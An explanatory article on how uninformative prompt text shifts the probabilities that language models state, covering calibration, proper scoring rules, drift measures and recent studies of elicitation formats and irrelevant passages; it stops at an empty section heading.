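# How uninformative inputs shift the probabilities that language models state, and what this means for using their risk estimates

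## What an uninformative input should do to a forecast

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text, called the prompt. Many people now use these models to estimate how likely an event is, such as a recession or a fall in a share price. The model replies with a number, its stated probability, which can depend on anything in the prompt, including sentences unrelated to the event.

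Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave models a stock's last 60 daily returns, scaled by their standard deviation, and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range, such as a loss of more than one standard deviation. In some prompts they added a note from the person requesting the forecast: "I had coffee this morning, by the way." The coffee doesn't affect the share price, so a forecaster who would answer 10% without the note, to use an invented figure, should also answer 10% with it. If the answer rises to 20%, the extra ten percentage points are drift, a change in the stated probability caused by an uninformative input.

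### The irrelevance condition

Write H for the event and E for the added text. The conditional probability P(H given E) is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of E. A fair die lands on 1 with probability 1/6, but with probability 1/3 given that it lands on an odd number. News that a coin in another room came up heads leaves the figure at 1/6. E is irrelevant to H when

P(H given E) = P(H).

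*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) includes background knowledge on both sides of the condition. This matters because a headline can be informative the first time a forecaster reads it, but a second copy adds nothing once the headline is part of that background.

Bayes' rule makes the condition easier to check. The odds of an event H are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. New text E should multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio, P(E given H) / P(E given not H), which is 1 for irrelevant text. A sentence is therefore irrelevant if it would appear in the prompt just as often before a large loss as before an ordinary day. The coffee note clearly meets this test. Another of Andrews and Sarkar's notes, "I'm feeling really optimistic about this", is less clear, and they concede that optimism about a stock might have some basis. A shift in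 the forecast after a borderline remark like that is not necessarily a mistake.

Uninformative inputs come in several kinds:

- Unrelated text, such as the short description of a town library that Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used as a placebo in a coin-tossing problem.
- Passing remarks by the person asking. "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" is one, and it also contains a possible anchor, a number that pulls an estimate towards itself.
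- Data displays that look relevant and hold nothing. The prompt template of *LEAF* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, has a section for evidence that reads "N/A" when there is none. (Even this may be slightly informative, if a search for news came back empty.)
- Repeated material, such as a second copy of a headline or a tally of figures that the prompt already lists.
- The model's own earlier output, for example an estimate that it worked out from the same facts earlier in the conversation.

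The irrelevance condition needs a qualification for repeated material and earlier output, because it assumes a reasoner that has already drawn every conclusion the prompt allows. Language models often have not. In two of the smaller models that Li and colleagues tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the estimate of a coin's bias hardly followed a written-out record of 64 tosses. The slopes were 0.02 and 0.20, where 1 means that the estimate tracks the share of heads exactly. When the prompt gave the totals of heads and tails instead, the slopes were 0.5 or higher. An ideal observer would learn the same thing about the bias from the totals as from the record. If adding the totals to the record changes a model's answer, the mistake may be in the answer it gave from the record alone.

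### What "true probability" can mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes the support that evidence gives to a claim, a person's degree of confidence, and physical chance, such as that of a radium atom decaying. Here, the true probability of an event is of the first kind, meaning its probability given the available information. A loss tomorrow can have a 10% probability given the evidence in the prompt, even if someone with inside knowledge is already certain it will happen.

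Not everyone accepts that such a number exists. *Calibration of probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1982) describes a subjectivist view in which a probability expresses an internal state and there is nothing "correct" in reality to compare it with. The dispute matters less in practice than it may seem, because some ways of checking a forecast don't depend on settling it.

A constructed problem gives the cleanest check because its correct answer can be calculated exactly. In Li and colleagues' problem, a coin has an unknown bias. If an observer considers every bias equally likely beforehand and then sees k heads in n tosses, they should give the next toss a probability of (k+1)/(n+2) of landing heads. After 16 heads in 64 tosses, that is 17/66, or about 26%. This answer is exact only under the stated assumption about the bias.

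Outside such problems, observed frequencies can be used to estimate the true probability. If six of the last 60 returns were losses of more than one standard deviation, the base rate is 10%. The weakness of this method is that the rate depends on which days are counted. It might be different over the last ten years, or on days that followed a fall. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Dawid discussed a proposal to define the true probability of rain as the frequency of rain on all days that are alike in every relevant respect. Dawid doubted that anyone could identify those days in practice, or that two forecasters would agree on them.

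The remaining check is to compare forecasts with outcomes. A 70% forecast is not refuted when the event fails to happen, but many outcomes together can show that a forecaster's probabilities are wrong. Lichtenstein and colleagues imagine a judge who assigns 0.7 to 10,000 independent propositions, of which only 25 turn out true. Those probabilities are clearly wrong. A test of calibration also needs to ask about outcomes that did not happen. In the *LEAF* template, the model must give the probability of a named outcome, and that outcome is the one that eventually won on the prediction market Polymarket. If every question in a test had this form, a model could get a perfect score by always answering 100%.

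Drift can show that a forecast is wrong without any record of the outcome. If the added text is irrelevant, the true probability is the same for both prompts, so two different answers cannot both be correct. The larger of the two errors is at least half the gap between the answers. If the answers are 10% and 20%, for example, at least one is off by five percentage points or more. This holds even for events that will resolve in ten years or whose outcome nobody will ever record.

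A forecast can stay the same after an uninformative input and still be poor. A model that answered 50% to every question would never drift, but it would be nearly useless. Stated probabilities can also be coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability, without being accurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. A forecast should also move when real evidence arrives. Li and colleagues told models that a source had reported a certain probability of heads, showed them sixteen new tosses, and asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred. Llama-3.1-8B stuck to the reported rate despite the new tosses, and an answer that rigid would pass any test with irrelevant text.

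### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Dawid notes that calibration alone does not make forecasts good, because someone who always gave the long-run frequency of rain would be calibrated without distinguishing wet days from dry ones. Forecasts can also be calibrated overall but not within a subset of cases. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster must expect to be calibrated in any long series of cases selected using information available at the time of the forecast. A stray remark in the prompt is such information, so a model's forecasts should be calibrated both among prompts with the remark and among prompts without it.

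The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart in one figure. It is the average of (p - y)^2 over all forecasts, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the score for weather forecasts and summed over both classes, rain and no rain, so the original figures are twice those of the form used today.

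Now suppose the true probability is q. The event happens with probability q and costs (1 - p)^2; it fails to happen with probability 1 - q and costs p^2. The expected score is therefore

q(1 - p)^2 + (1 - q)p^2 = q - 2pq + p^2 = q(1 - q) + (p - q)^2.

The term q(1 - q) is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. The term (p - q)^2 is the penalty for stating the wrong number. With q = 0.10 and p = 0.20, the expected score is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10, whereas a forecast of 0.10 would have scored 0.09. In Brier's own example, it rained on three of ten occasions. A constant forecast of 30% scored 0.42 in the doubled form, and a constant 20% scored 0.44. Halving these scores gives 0.21 and 0.22, which again differ by (0.10)^2.

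Because the second term is zero only when p = q, a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call scores with this property strictly proper. Many natural-looking scores lack it. For example, if the penalty were the absolute difference between p and y, the best forecast for a 10% risk would be 0%.

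Stating double the true risk is a serious error, but in this example it worsens the expected score only from 0.09 to 0.10. With a few hundred resolved questions, chance alone could hide a difference of that size. Comparing two answers to the same question is a much more sensitive test for this error.

### Measuring drift

The simplest measure is the difference in percentage points. By this measure, a move from 2% to 5% is the same size as a move from 50% to 53%. That is appropriate for some purposes, since the expected loss on a fixed sum of money grows by the same amount in both cases, as does the Brier penalty.

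A move from 2% to 5% changes the odds much more than a move from 50% to 53%, though both are three percentage points. At 2% the odds are 1 to 49, and at 5% they are 1 to 19, so they multiply by about 2.6. From 50% to 53% they multiply by about 1.13. Drift in log-odds is the change in ln(p/(1 - p)), which is about 0.95 for the first move and 0.12 for the second. By Bayes' rule, this change is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio that would have justified the shift. A model that goes from 2% to 5% after a remark about coffee has shifted as much as it should for evidence that is about 2.6 times as likely to appear if the event is coming as if it is not.

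| Change in stated probability | Percentage points | Log-odds | Likelihood ratio that would justify it | Added Brier score | Added logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 5% | 3 | 0.95 | 2.6 | 0.0009 | 0.012 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 | 2.25 | 0.0100 | 0.037 |
| 50% to 53% | 3 | 0.12 | 1.13 | 0.0009 | 0.002 |

The last two columns assume that the lower figure was the true probability. The logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalises the move from 2% to 5% nearly seven times as heavily as the move from 50% to 53%.

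Log-odds also have defects. They are infinite at 0% and 100%, so anyone who uses them must decide how to treat those answers. They also magnify rounding near the ends of the scale. If a model answers in whole percentages, a move from 1% to 2% is a shift of 0.70 in log-odds. A reader needs both measures to tell whether a shift has large consequences, reflects a serious misreading of the evidence, or only looks large because of how it is measured.

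The average drift over many questions can be signed or absolute. Suppose a remark raises the stated probability by ten percentage points on half of the questions and lowers it by ten points on the rest. The average signed drift is zero, and the average absolute drift is ten points. A signed average of zero would be reassuring if the remark were genuine news, because a forecaster should expect news, before seeing it, to move the forecast by zero on average. But uninformative text should not move any forecast at all. If the original answers were right, these shifts add 0.01 to the expected Brier score even though they cancel out in the signed average.

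More generally, a drift of d changes the expected score by 2d(p - q) + d^2, where p is the answer before the shift. The first term can be negative. If a model overstates a risk, an irrelevant sentence that lowers its answer may bring it closer to the truth, and its score will then improve by luck.

The signed average is still useful because a steady shift in one direction is easier to correct than shifts in both directions. A constant shift preserves the ranking of the forecasts, while random shifts make high-risk and low-risk cases harder to tell apart. Absolute drift needs to be compared with the drift from repeating the same prompt, because a model may answer an identical prompt differently and any difference, up or down, adds to absolute drift. Andrews and Sarkar found little of this variation in GPT-OSS-120B, the model they studied most closely, where 95% of answers were the same in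 all five repeats. Other models may vary more.

### Forecasts of events and confidence in an answer

Some of the research on irrelevant text studies a model's confidence in its own answers rather than its forecasts. When a model states the probability that a stock will fall tomorrow, the prompt fixes the event. But if it answers a science question and then states how confident it is that its answer is correct, the event is "this answer is right", which depends partly on the answer the model chose.

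The irrelevance condition applies cleanly only to a fixed event, one that the input cannot affect. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo questions from the science dataset SciQ, sometimes with the supporting evidence for a different question. The model's average stated confidence fell from 0.851 with no evidence to 0.714 with the misplaced evidence, and its accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.53. The unrelated text made wrong answers more common, so lower confidence was appropriate to that extent. In a forecast of a fixed event, the same drop of almost 14 points would be drift. The model was overconfident by about 18 points in both conditions.

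A forecasting prompt can mix the two quantities. The prompt in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) asks the model for its best guess about what will happen and then for the probability that this guess is correct. As long as the guess stays the same, the probability is an ordinary event forecast, and its drift is easy to measure. If an added sentence changes the guess, the probabilities before and after the change refer to different events, and the difference between them is not drift. A prompt that names the outcome in advance, as the *LEAF* template does, avoids this problem.

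## What a model states when it has little to go on

To measure drift, a researcher first needs the probability a model states without the uninformative text. When the prompt contains few facts about the event, that probability depends mostly on what the model learned in training and on how the researcher asks for it.

In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately models can estimate from this background knowledge. They calculated 178 statistics from salary, company-funding and health records, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes whose blood mercury falls within a certain range. Few of these statistics are likely to appear in print, so a model must estimate them from related facts. With no data in the prompt, each model gave a central estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. The estimates were roughly as accurate as those calculated from five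 randomly chosen records. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, came closer than a five-record sample 74% of the time on the health statistics but only 37% of the time on salaries. Against 30-record samples, the figures fell to 38% and 9%. The models' stated confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy.

These are averages rather than events, but a model with no data on next year's recession must start from the same kind of knowledge. Even a rough estimate can help, since combining o4-mini's estimate with the sampled records usually worked better than using the records alone.

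### Two ways of asking about the same person

A model can state very different probabilities from the same knowledge, depending on how it is asked. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) showed this in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, using records from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey. They rewrote each person's record as a list of short sentences giving age, sex, place of birth and other facts, then tested 17 models on five prediction tasks. The main task was to predict whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. Ten such facts don't determine someone's income, so a good forecast will often be well away from 0% and 100%.

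In the multiple-choice format, the prompt offered two answers, A and B, one for income below $50,000 and one for income above it. The researchers calculated the risk score from the token probabilities, the probabilities the model assigns to each letter as the next piece of text, rather than from the letter it would have chosen. The score was the probability of the "above" letter divided by the total for both letters. Because models tend to favour one position in a list, the researchers averaged the scores over both orders of the answers.

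In the other format, the model had to answer the question "What is the probability that this person's yearly income is above $50,000?" with a number between 0 and 1. This is much closer to how people normally ask for a forecast.

To measure calibration, Cruz and colleagues sorted the scores into ten bands and compared the average score in each band with the share of people in it who earned more than $50,000. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of people in each band. They measured predictive signal with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen high earner gets a higher score than a randomly chosen low earner. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows some of their results on the income task. A base model has learned only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow requests.

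| Model | ECE, multiple choice | ECE, written number | Brier score, multiple choice | Brier score, written number | AUC, multiple choice | AUC, written number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, tuned | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, tuned | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
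| Yi 34B, tuned | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

In the multiple-choice format, base models gave nearly everyone a score close to 50%, which overstated the uncertainty. Tuned models often gave scores near 0% or 100%. The two versions of Llama 3 70B ranked people equally well, but the base version was underconfident by 7 percentage points on average and the tuned version was overconfident by 22.

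Cruz and colleagues also gave the base and tuned versions of Mixtral 8x7B only a person's place of birth and race, then added further facts two at a time. Both versions were less confident when they had fewer facts, as they should have been. But the tuned version's scores were still far more spread out, with a standard deviation between 0.16 and 0.41 depending on the number of facts, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 for the base version.

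Asking for a written number improved the calibration of most tuned models, but not Yi 34B, and base models gave mixed results. The improvement can matter a lot. About 37% of the people in the income test earned more than $50,000, so a forecaster who said 37% for everyone would have a Brier score of 0.23. GPT-4o mini's multiple-choice scores ranked people well but had a slightly worse Brier score than that. Its written numbers did much better, at 0.16.

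Written answers, however, had slightly less predictive signal on four of the five tasks. They took only a few different values, so many people received the same number, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that these ties explain the loss.

A model can state well-calibrated probabilities even when it has almost no useful information. In predicting whether someone had changed address, tuned Mixtral 8x22B could hardly rank people by likelihood, with an AUC of 0.51 in one format and 0.54 in the other. Its written numbers were still well calibrated (ECE 0.05), and their Brier score of 0.20 was about what stating the base rate for everyone would score. Its multiple-choice scores had a Brier score of 0.40, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

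A model's good calibration on one question is a poor guide to its calibration on another. When the models wrote their probabilities as numbers, GPT-4o mini had an ECE of 0.05 on income and 0.23 on employment, whereas tuned Llama 3 70B had 0.25 on income and 0.05 on employment. Anyone who compared them on only one of these tasks would have chosen the worse-calibrated model for the other.

These models are now old. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2025) extended the multiple-choice method to 316 tasks from 31 datasets, but the four models it tested, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, were not much newer. The median ECE across datasets was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for Llama-3.1-8B, so the poor calibration was not limited to census data.

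Ren and colleagues, however, often found scores that were too high, or too low, across a whole task. This differs from overconfidence, in which a model states probabilities that are too low for unlikely events and too high for likely ones. The models they tested generally gave higher scores to people at higher risk, but the scores didn't match how common the outcome was. Some data on the base rate could largely correct this error, because the ranking is already useful.

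### Round numbers and the ends of the scale

Newer models still state only a few different numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available numbers, and its three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 on 68% of questions, but only 79% of those answers were correct.

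On a scale from 0 to 20, confidence was a somewhat better guide to whether the answer was right, although the gain was small for GPT-5.2. When the scale started at 60, the models' confidence ratings still clustered near the top. This suggests that the models partly default to familiar numbers instead of fitting their confidence to the given scale. Dai and Wang studied confidence in answers, and forecasts of fixed events may cluster differently.

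Clustering makes drift hard to measure from a single answer. If a model answers mostly in multiples of five, a small influence will usually leave its answer unchanged and occasionally move it by five points. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the added text had no effect, and a five-point jump may exaggerate the effect. Averaging over many questions measures the effect more accurately, as does using token probabilities where they are available.

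Models can also answer near the ends of the scale when asked to write a number. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, built the ProbCOPA dataset from 210 everyday inferences. One item states that a drought occurred in a region and asks how likely it is that the crops perished. Another asks how likely it is, given the same drought, that the water became contaminated. Between 25 and 30 people rated each item on a slider from 0 to 100. Eight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, each rated every item 30 times using the same guide to the scale.

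The human ratings peaked near the bottom, middle and top of the scale, with many in between. The models rarely gave middle values. GPT-5 was the least extreme of the three models plotted in the main text, but it too rarely gave values in the very middle. Models and people largely agreed about items that people considered very likely or very unlikely, but disagreed about the rest.

Kamath and colleagues tried several remedies on a sample of 30 items. More reasoning effort made no statistically significant difference to any model's median rating on any item. Neither changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, nor asking the model to adopt a persona produced a human-like spread. In 90 of 100 reasoning texts that the researchers read, the model explicitly considered alternative outcomes before giving its number, so the models were not simply overlooking other possibilities.

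The researchers see this as another sign of overconfidence. They may well be right, but ProbCOPA cannot establish it, because the drought is fictional and nobody can check how often the crops perish. The human ratings used for comparison are not true probabilities, so a model that gives 85% where the median person says 60% could be closer to the truth. People also disagreed most about the items in the middle, and they did not closely agree that any item was moderately likely.

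### One estimate or five

Asking for several estimates is one possible remedy when a single answer tends to land at the ends of the scale. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) gives an example with OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol. The prompt describes a keen birdwatcher named Tomasz and asks for the probability that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. The model answered 2% when asked for one number. When asked for five estimates, each with a weight for how likely it was, the model gave 0.5% (weight 0.15), 1% (0.30), 2% (0.30), 3% (0.15) and 5% (0.10). The weighted average is 1.925%, so the format made almost no difference here.

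It made much more difference in a companion study that used image captions, *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026). The model read a caption and estimated the probability of a statement about the scene. In separate calls, it estimated the same probability after reading one extra sentence, which human annotators had labelled as making the statement more or less likely. Jhang ran this test on 15 configurations, each a model run in a particular way, and counted the answers that were at most 5% or at least 95%.

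When the prompt asked for five weighted estimates, the share of answers at the ends fell in all 15 configurations, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. It fell from 29.6% to 4.3% for Qwen3-8B, from 42.0% to 4.9% for OLMo-2-7B, and from 25.2% to 14.4% for gpt-6.1-sol.

Part of the drop in extreme answers comes from averaging itself. No estimate can exceed 100%, so an average reaches 95% only if nearly all the weight is on very high numbers. Five equally weighted estimates of 100%, 100%, 95%, 90% and 80% average 93%, so the answer no longer counts as extreme even though it still puts the statement close to certain. The captions come with no correct probabilities to compare against, so a drop in extreme answers doesn't show that the answers are better.

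Using five estimates instead of one also often made the models less responsive to the extra sentence. The sentence moved Qwen3-8B's single estimate by an average of 18.6 points in the labelled direction, but moved the weighted average of five estimates by 10.7 points. For OLMo-2-7B, the shift fell from 20.0 points to 6.3, while for gpt-6.1-sol it fell by only 2.5 points. Across all 15 configurations, the change in the shift ranged from a decrease of 13.7 points to an increase of 0.5.

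Averaging explains some but not all of these losses. For gpt-oss-120b, the weighted average moved 2.3 points less than the single estimate, but the highest-weighted estimate moved 1.7 points more, so averaging diluted the model's response to the evidence. For OLMo-2-7B, even the highest-weighted estimate moved by only about 5.5 points, so the estimates themselves had largely stopped responding to the new sentence.

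Some of the extra movement also went the wrong way. When Qwen3-8B gave single estimates, 23% of the sentences that should have raised its answer left it unchanged, and 14% lowered it. With five estimates, only 5% left it unchanged, but 34% lowered it. In a test of irrelevant text, the five-estimate format may cause an answer that would have stayed at 100% to move a little on every call, which makes repeated runs of the original prompt even more necessary.

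### A problem with a known answer

Problems with an exact solution can show whether the five-estimate format makes answers more accurate. Jhang included many of them in the study with the birdwatcher question. In one, 10% of cases have a property. A test detects 90% of the cases that have it and wrongly flags 10% of those that do not. The question is how likely a flagged case is to have the property.

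Of 10,000 cases, 1,000 have the property, and the test flags 900 of them. It also flags 900 of the other 9,000. Half of the flagged cases therefore have the property, and the answer is 50%. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.50.

A base rate of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. A flag is nine times as likely for a case with the property as for one without it, so it multiplies the odds by nine and makes them even, which is a probability of 50%. With a base rate of 1%, the probability would be 8.3%, and with 30% it would be 79.4%. Someone who ignores the base rate and repeats the test's hit rate will say 90% in all three cases.

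Smaller models sometimes answer with a figure from the question. In one part of the study, Qwen3-8B answered problems of this kind, written as stories, on a scale from 0 to 100. Of its 32 answers, 14 matched one of the three percentages in the story. Jhang notes that a match does not prove copying, but these answers are hard to explain as careful updates of a base rate.

The main comparison of formats used four models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 26B, and measured how far their answers to Bayesian problems were from the correct probability. The average errors were:

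| What the prompt asked for | Average error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 |
| Step-by-step working, then one estimate | 0.76 |
| Five estimates without weights | 7.75 |
| Five estimates with weights | 10.51 |

Asking for five weighted estimates raised the error by 2.75 points (95% interval 1.75 to 3.79) compared with asking for five unweighted ones, and by 5.46 points compared with asking for a single estimate. When Jhang averaged the same five weighted estimates with equal weights, the error changed by only 0.05 points, so the increase came almost entirely from the models writing worse estimates when asked for weights.

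Five estimates did help on another kind of problem, where the prompt described the same facts either as success rates or as failure rates. The average error was 7.89 points for a single estimate, 0.08 for five unweighted estimates and 2.13 for five weighted ones. Working step by step reduced it to 0.00 points. For problems that a model can calculate, working through the steps was therefore the most reliable choice, and changing the number of estimates had a less predictable effect.

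Stronger models may not need the help. In an earlier part of the study, six configurations received the figures for the Bayesian problems in a structured form, and their single answers were already close to correct. An ordinary forecast is harder because the model is not given the base rate or the hit rate, and careful arithmetic cannot make up for not knowing them.

### What 50% can mean

The correct answer to the worked problem is 50%, which is also the number many people give when they have no idea. A forecaster who did the Bayesian calculation would get the same score as one who gave up and wrote 50%.

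Surveys that asked people about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, got a surprising number of answers at exactly 50. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, found that the excess appeared when people could write any number and vanished when they chose from a scale with explicit options. They concluded that some people had used "fifty-fifty" to mean they had no idea. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, pointed out that this misleads analysts, who will take the figure as a real probability.

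In a later survey, reported in *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to estimate their chances of living or dying in the next ten years. They then asked whether each answer was a good estimate or whether the person didn't know. People were more likely to choose "don't know" when they had answered 50% than when they had given another number. The estimates they marked "don't know" were also less closely related to age and illness, which suggests that these estimates carried less information about the person's real risk.

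Taking such an answer as a probability estimate can lead to large errors. If an event has a true probability of 1%, a forecaster who says 1% has an expected Brier score of about 0.01, while one who says 50% has 0.25. A forecaster also can't use 50% as a neutral answer to every question. If a prompt divides tomorrow's share returns into large losses, large gains and everything in between, a forecaster who answers 50% for each gives probabilities that add up to 150%.

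These surveys concern people, and a model may arrive at 50% for other reasons. The base models in the census study scored nearly everyone close to 50% because they gave similar probabilities to the letters A and B. That could reflect real uncertainty about income, or merely a weak association between the letters and the answers they stood for. Tuned models seem to do the opposite, at least on ProbCOPA, where they avoided mid-range probabilities even on items that divided people. Some of the mid-range human ratings in that dataset may be "no idea" answers, which would make the gap between people and models look larger than the difference in their actual estimates.

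The distinction affects how to interpret drift. Suppose a model answers 50% to a question about a rare disease, and 3% after someone adds an irrelevant sentence. This is very large drift by definition, but the first answer may have been a way of declining to estimate, in which case the added sentence happened to prompt an estimate. A follow-up question like Bruine de Bruin and Carman's might help show whether the 50% was an estimate, though models don't always judge accurately what they know. When Ren and colleagues asked models to rate how well they would do on a prediction task, the ratings predicted their actual performance comparatively poorly.

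Huang (2025), in *LLM-Prior*, gave Gemini 2.5 a cleaner way to express ignorance by asking for a Beta distribution to describe its uncertainty about a coin's bias, or chance of landing heads. Beta distributions are curves over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. When the prompt included the statement "I have no information about the coin. Any bias is equally likely," Gemini returned a = 1 and b = 1, the uniform distribution, which makes every bias equally likely. When the statement was instead that the coin was believed to be fair, with some confidence, Gemini returned a = 5 and b = 5, a curve that peaks at one half.

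Both distributions give the next toss a 50% chance of landing heads, so a model that could state only one number would give the same answer in both cases. After eight heads in ten tosses, however, the uniform distribution gives a probability of 9/12, or 75%, for another head, while the distribution centred on a fair coin gives 13/20, or 65%. A stated probability of 50% therefore doesn't show how firm the estimate is, and so how far real evidence should move it.

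Gemini's answer was correct, but the prompt contained most of the information needed to produce it. The prompt specified the unknown quantity, its range and the family of distributions, and it included the statement that every bias was equally likely. Gemini only had to translate that statement into two numbers. Without it, a uniform distribution would not be an obvious choice, because most real coins are close to fair and a model's answer should reflect that.

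Someone who asks for the chance of a recession next year doesn't tell the model what counts as a recession, which countries and decades to compare, or how much to rely on what it knows about them. The model has to decide all of this itself and then give a single number.

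## Unrelated text and irrelevant evidence

Most research on unrelated text measures how the text changes a model's answers to quiz questions and maths problems, and the model's confidence in those answers. These results are only indirect evidence about the probability the model would state for a recession or a fall in a share price.

### Evidence for a different question

Kim and colleagues shuffled the supporting passages within each dataset, so that each question came with the evidence for another question. The questions covered science (SciQ), general knowledge (TriviaQA) and school maths (GSM8K). The models had to give a short answer and the probability that it was correct, without any working. The table compares the results with those for the same questions without a passage.

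| Model | Dataset | Confidence, no passage | Confidence, wrong passage | Accuracy, no passage | Accuracy, wrong passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | SciQ | 0.851 | 0.714 | 0.670 | 0.530 |
| GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | 0.827 | 0.690 | 0.846 | 0.698 |
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 0.740 | 0.765 | 0.078 | 0.066 |
| GPT-4o | SciQ | 0.925 | 0.861 | 0.730 | 0.700 |
| GPT-4o | TriviaQA | 0.915 | 0.878 | 0.940 | 0.935 |
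| GPT-4o | GSM8K | 0.924 | 0.890 | 0.240 | 0.195 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | SciQ | 0.930 | 0.554 | 0.650 | 0.660 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | TriviaQA | 0.909 | 0.450 | 0.855 | 0.620 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | GSM8K | 0.987 | 0.546 | 0.165 | 0.150 |

These are old models, and the evidence is weaker than it may appear from the table. GPT-4o and Gemini answered only 200 questions per dataset. For the two GPT models together, the drop in confidence had a p-value of 0.059 and the drop in accuracy had a p-value of 0.066, both just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

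Gemini's stated confidence on the science questions fell by almost 38 percentage points, while its accuracy stayed the same. The average token probability of its answers, which Kim and colleagues measured separately, fell only from 0.900 to 0.864. The wording of the prompt may explain the difference, because they asked for the probability that the guess was correct "based on the given evidence". A literal reading calls for a low number whenever the passage is useless, even if the model can answer correctly without it. If Gemini followed the literal wording, its number reflected how well the passage supported the answer, and the drop is weak evidence that the model was less sure. This can't fully explain GPT-3.5's results, because that model also got more answers wrong.

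Kim and colleagues then tried passages from a different field, pairing the science and general-knowledge questions with maths evidence and the maths questions with general-knowledge evidence. Confidence and accuracy stayed closer to their levels without a passage. Unlike a maths problem, a passage on the wrong biology topic looks as if it might contain the answer to a biology question. Models may therefore be most affected by irrelevant text that a person would also have to read before ruling it out.

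### When confidence rises instead

Unrelated text can also raise confidence. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on questions paired with a passage that contained the answer, with and without two unrelated passages. Adding the unrelated passages raised the models' average confidence and made it a worse guide to which answers were right. The AUC, here the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than an incorrect one, fell by 8.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15.7% for a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

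One possible reason is that models write out less reasoning when irrelevant text comes before the question, as Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) found in *Reasoning Shift*. They put a long extract from Shakespeare's plays before each of 400 olympiad-level maths problems. The average length of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning fell from 24,180 tokens (words or parts of words) to 11,876, and its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0%. The reasoning became shorter in all five models they tested. When the researchers read some of the reasoning on easier problems, they found no sign that the extract had confused the model. The reasoning sometimes included a remark that the extract was irrelevant, then continued with the problem.

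Most of the lost text came after the model had reached its first candidate answer, where it would normally check its work. Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had nearly finished, deleted the last 64 tokens and let the model continue. It stopped reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases when the prompt contained only the original question, and in 46% when 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text came before the question. Words that often introduce a second look, such as "wait" and "alternatively", also became rarer. A model that checks its work less may find fewer reasons to doubt its answer, which could leave it more confident.

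The studies of confidence differ in too many ways to show when unrelated text will raise it and when it will lower it. Unrelated text may lower confidence when it replaces evidence, as in Kim and colleagues' test, and raise it when it is added to a good passage, as in Liu and colleagues' test. The rise could occur because a model treats more text as more support. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying only whether the text replaces evidence or is added to it, and the two tests also used different models.

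### Stable averages and unstable answers

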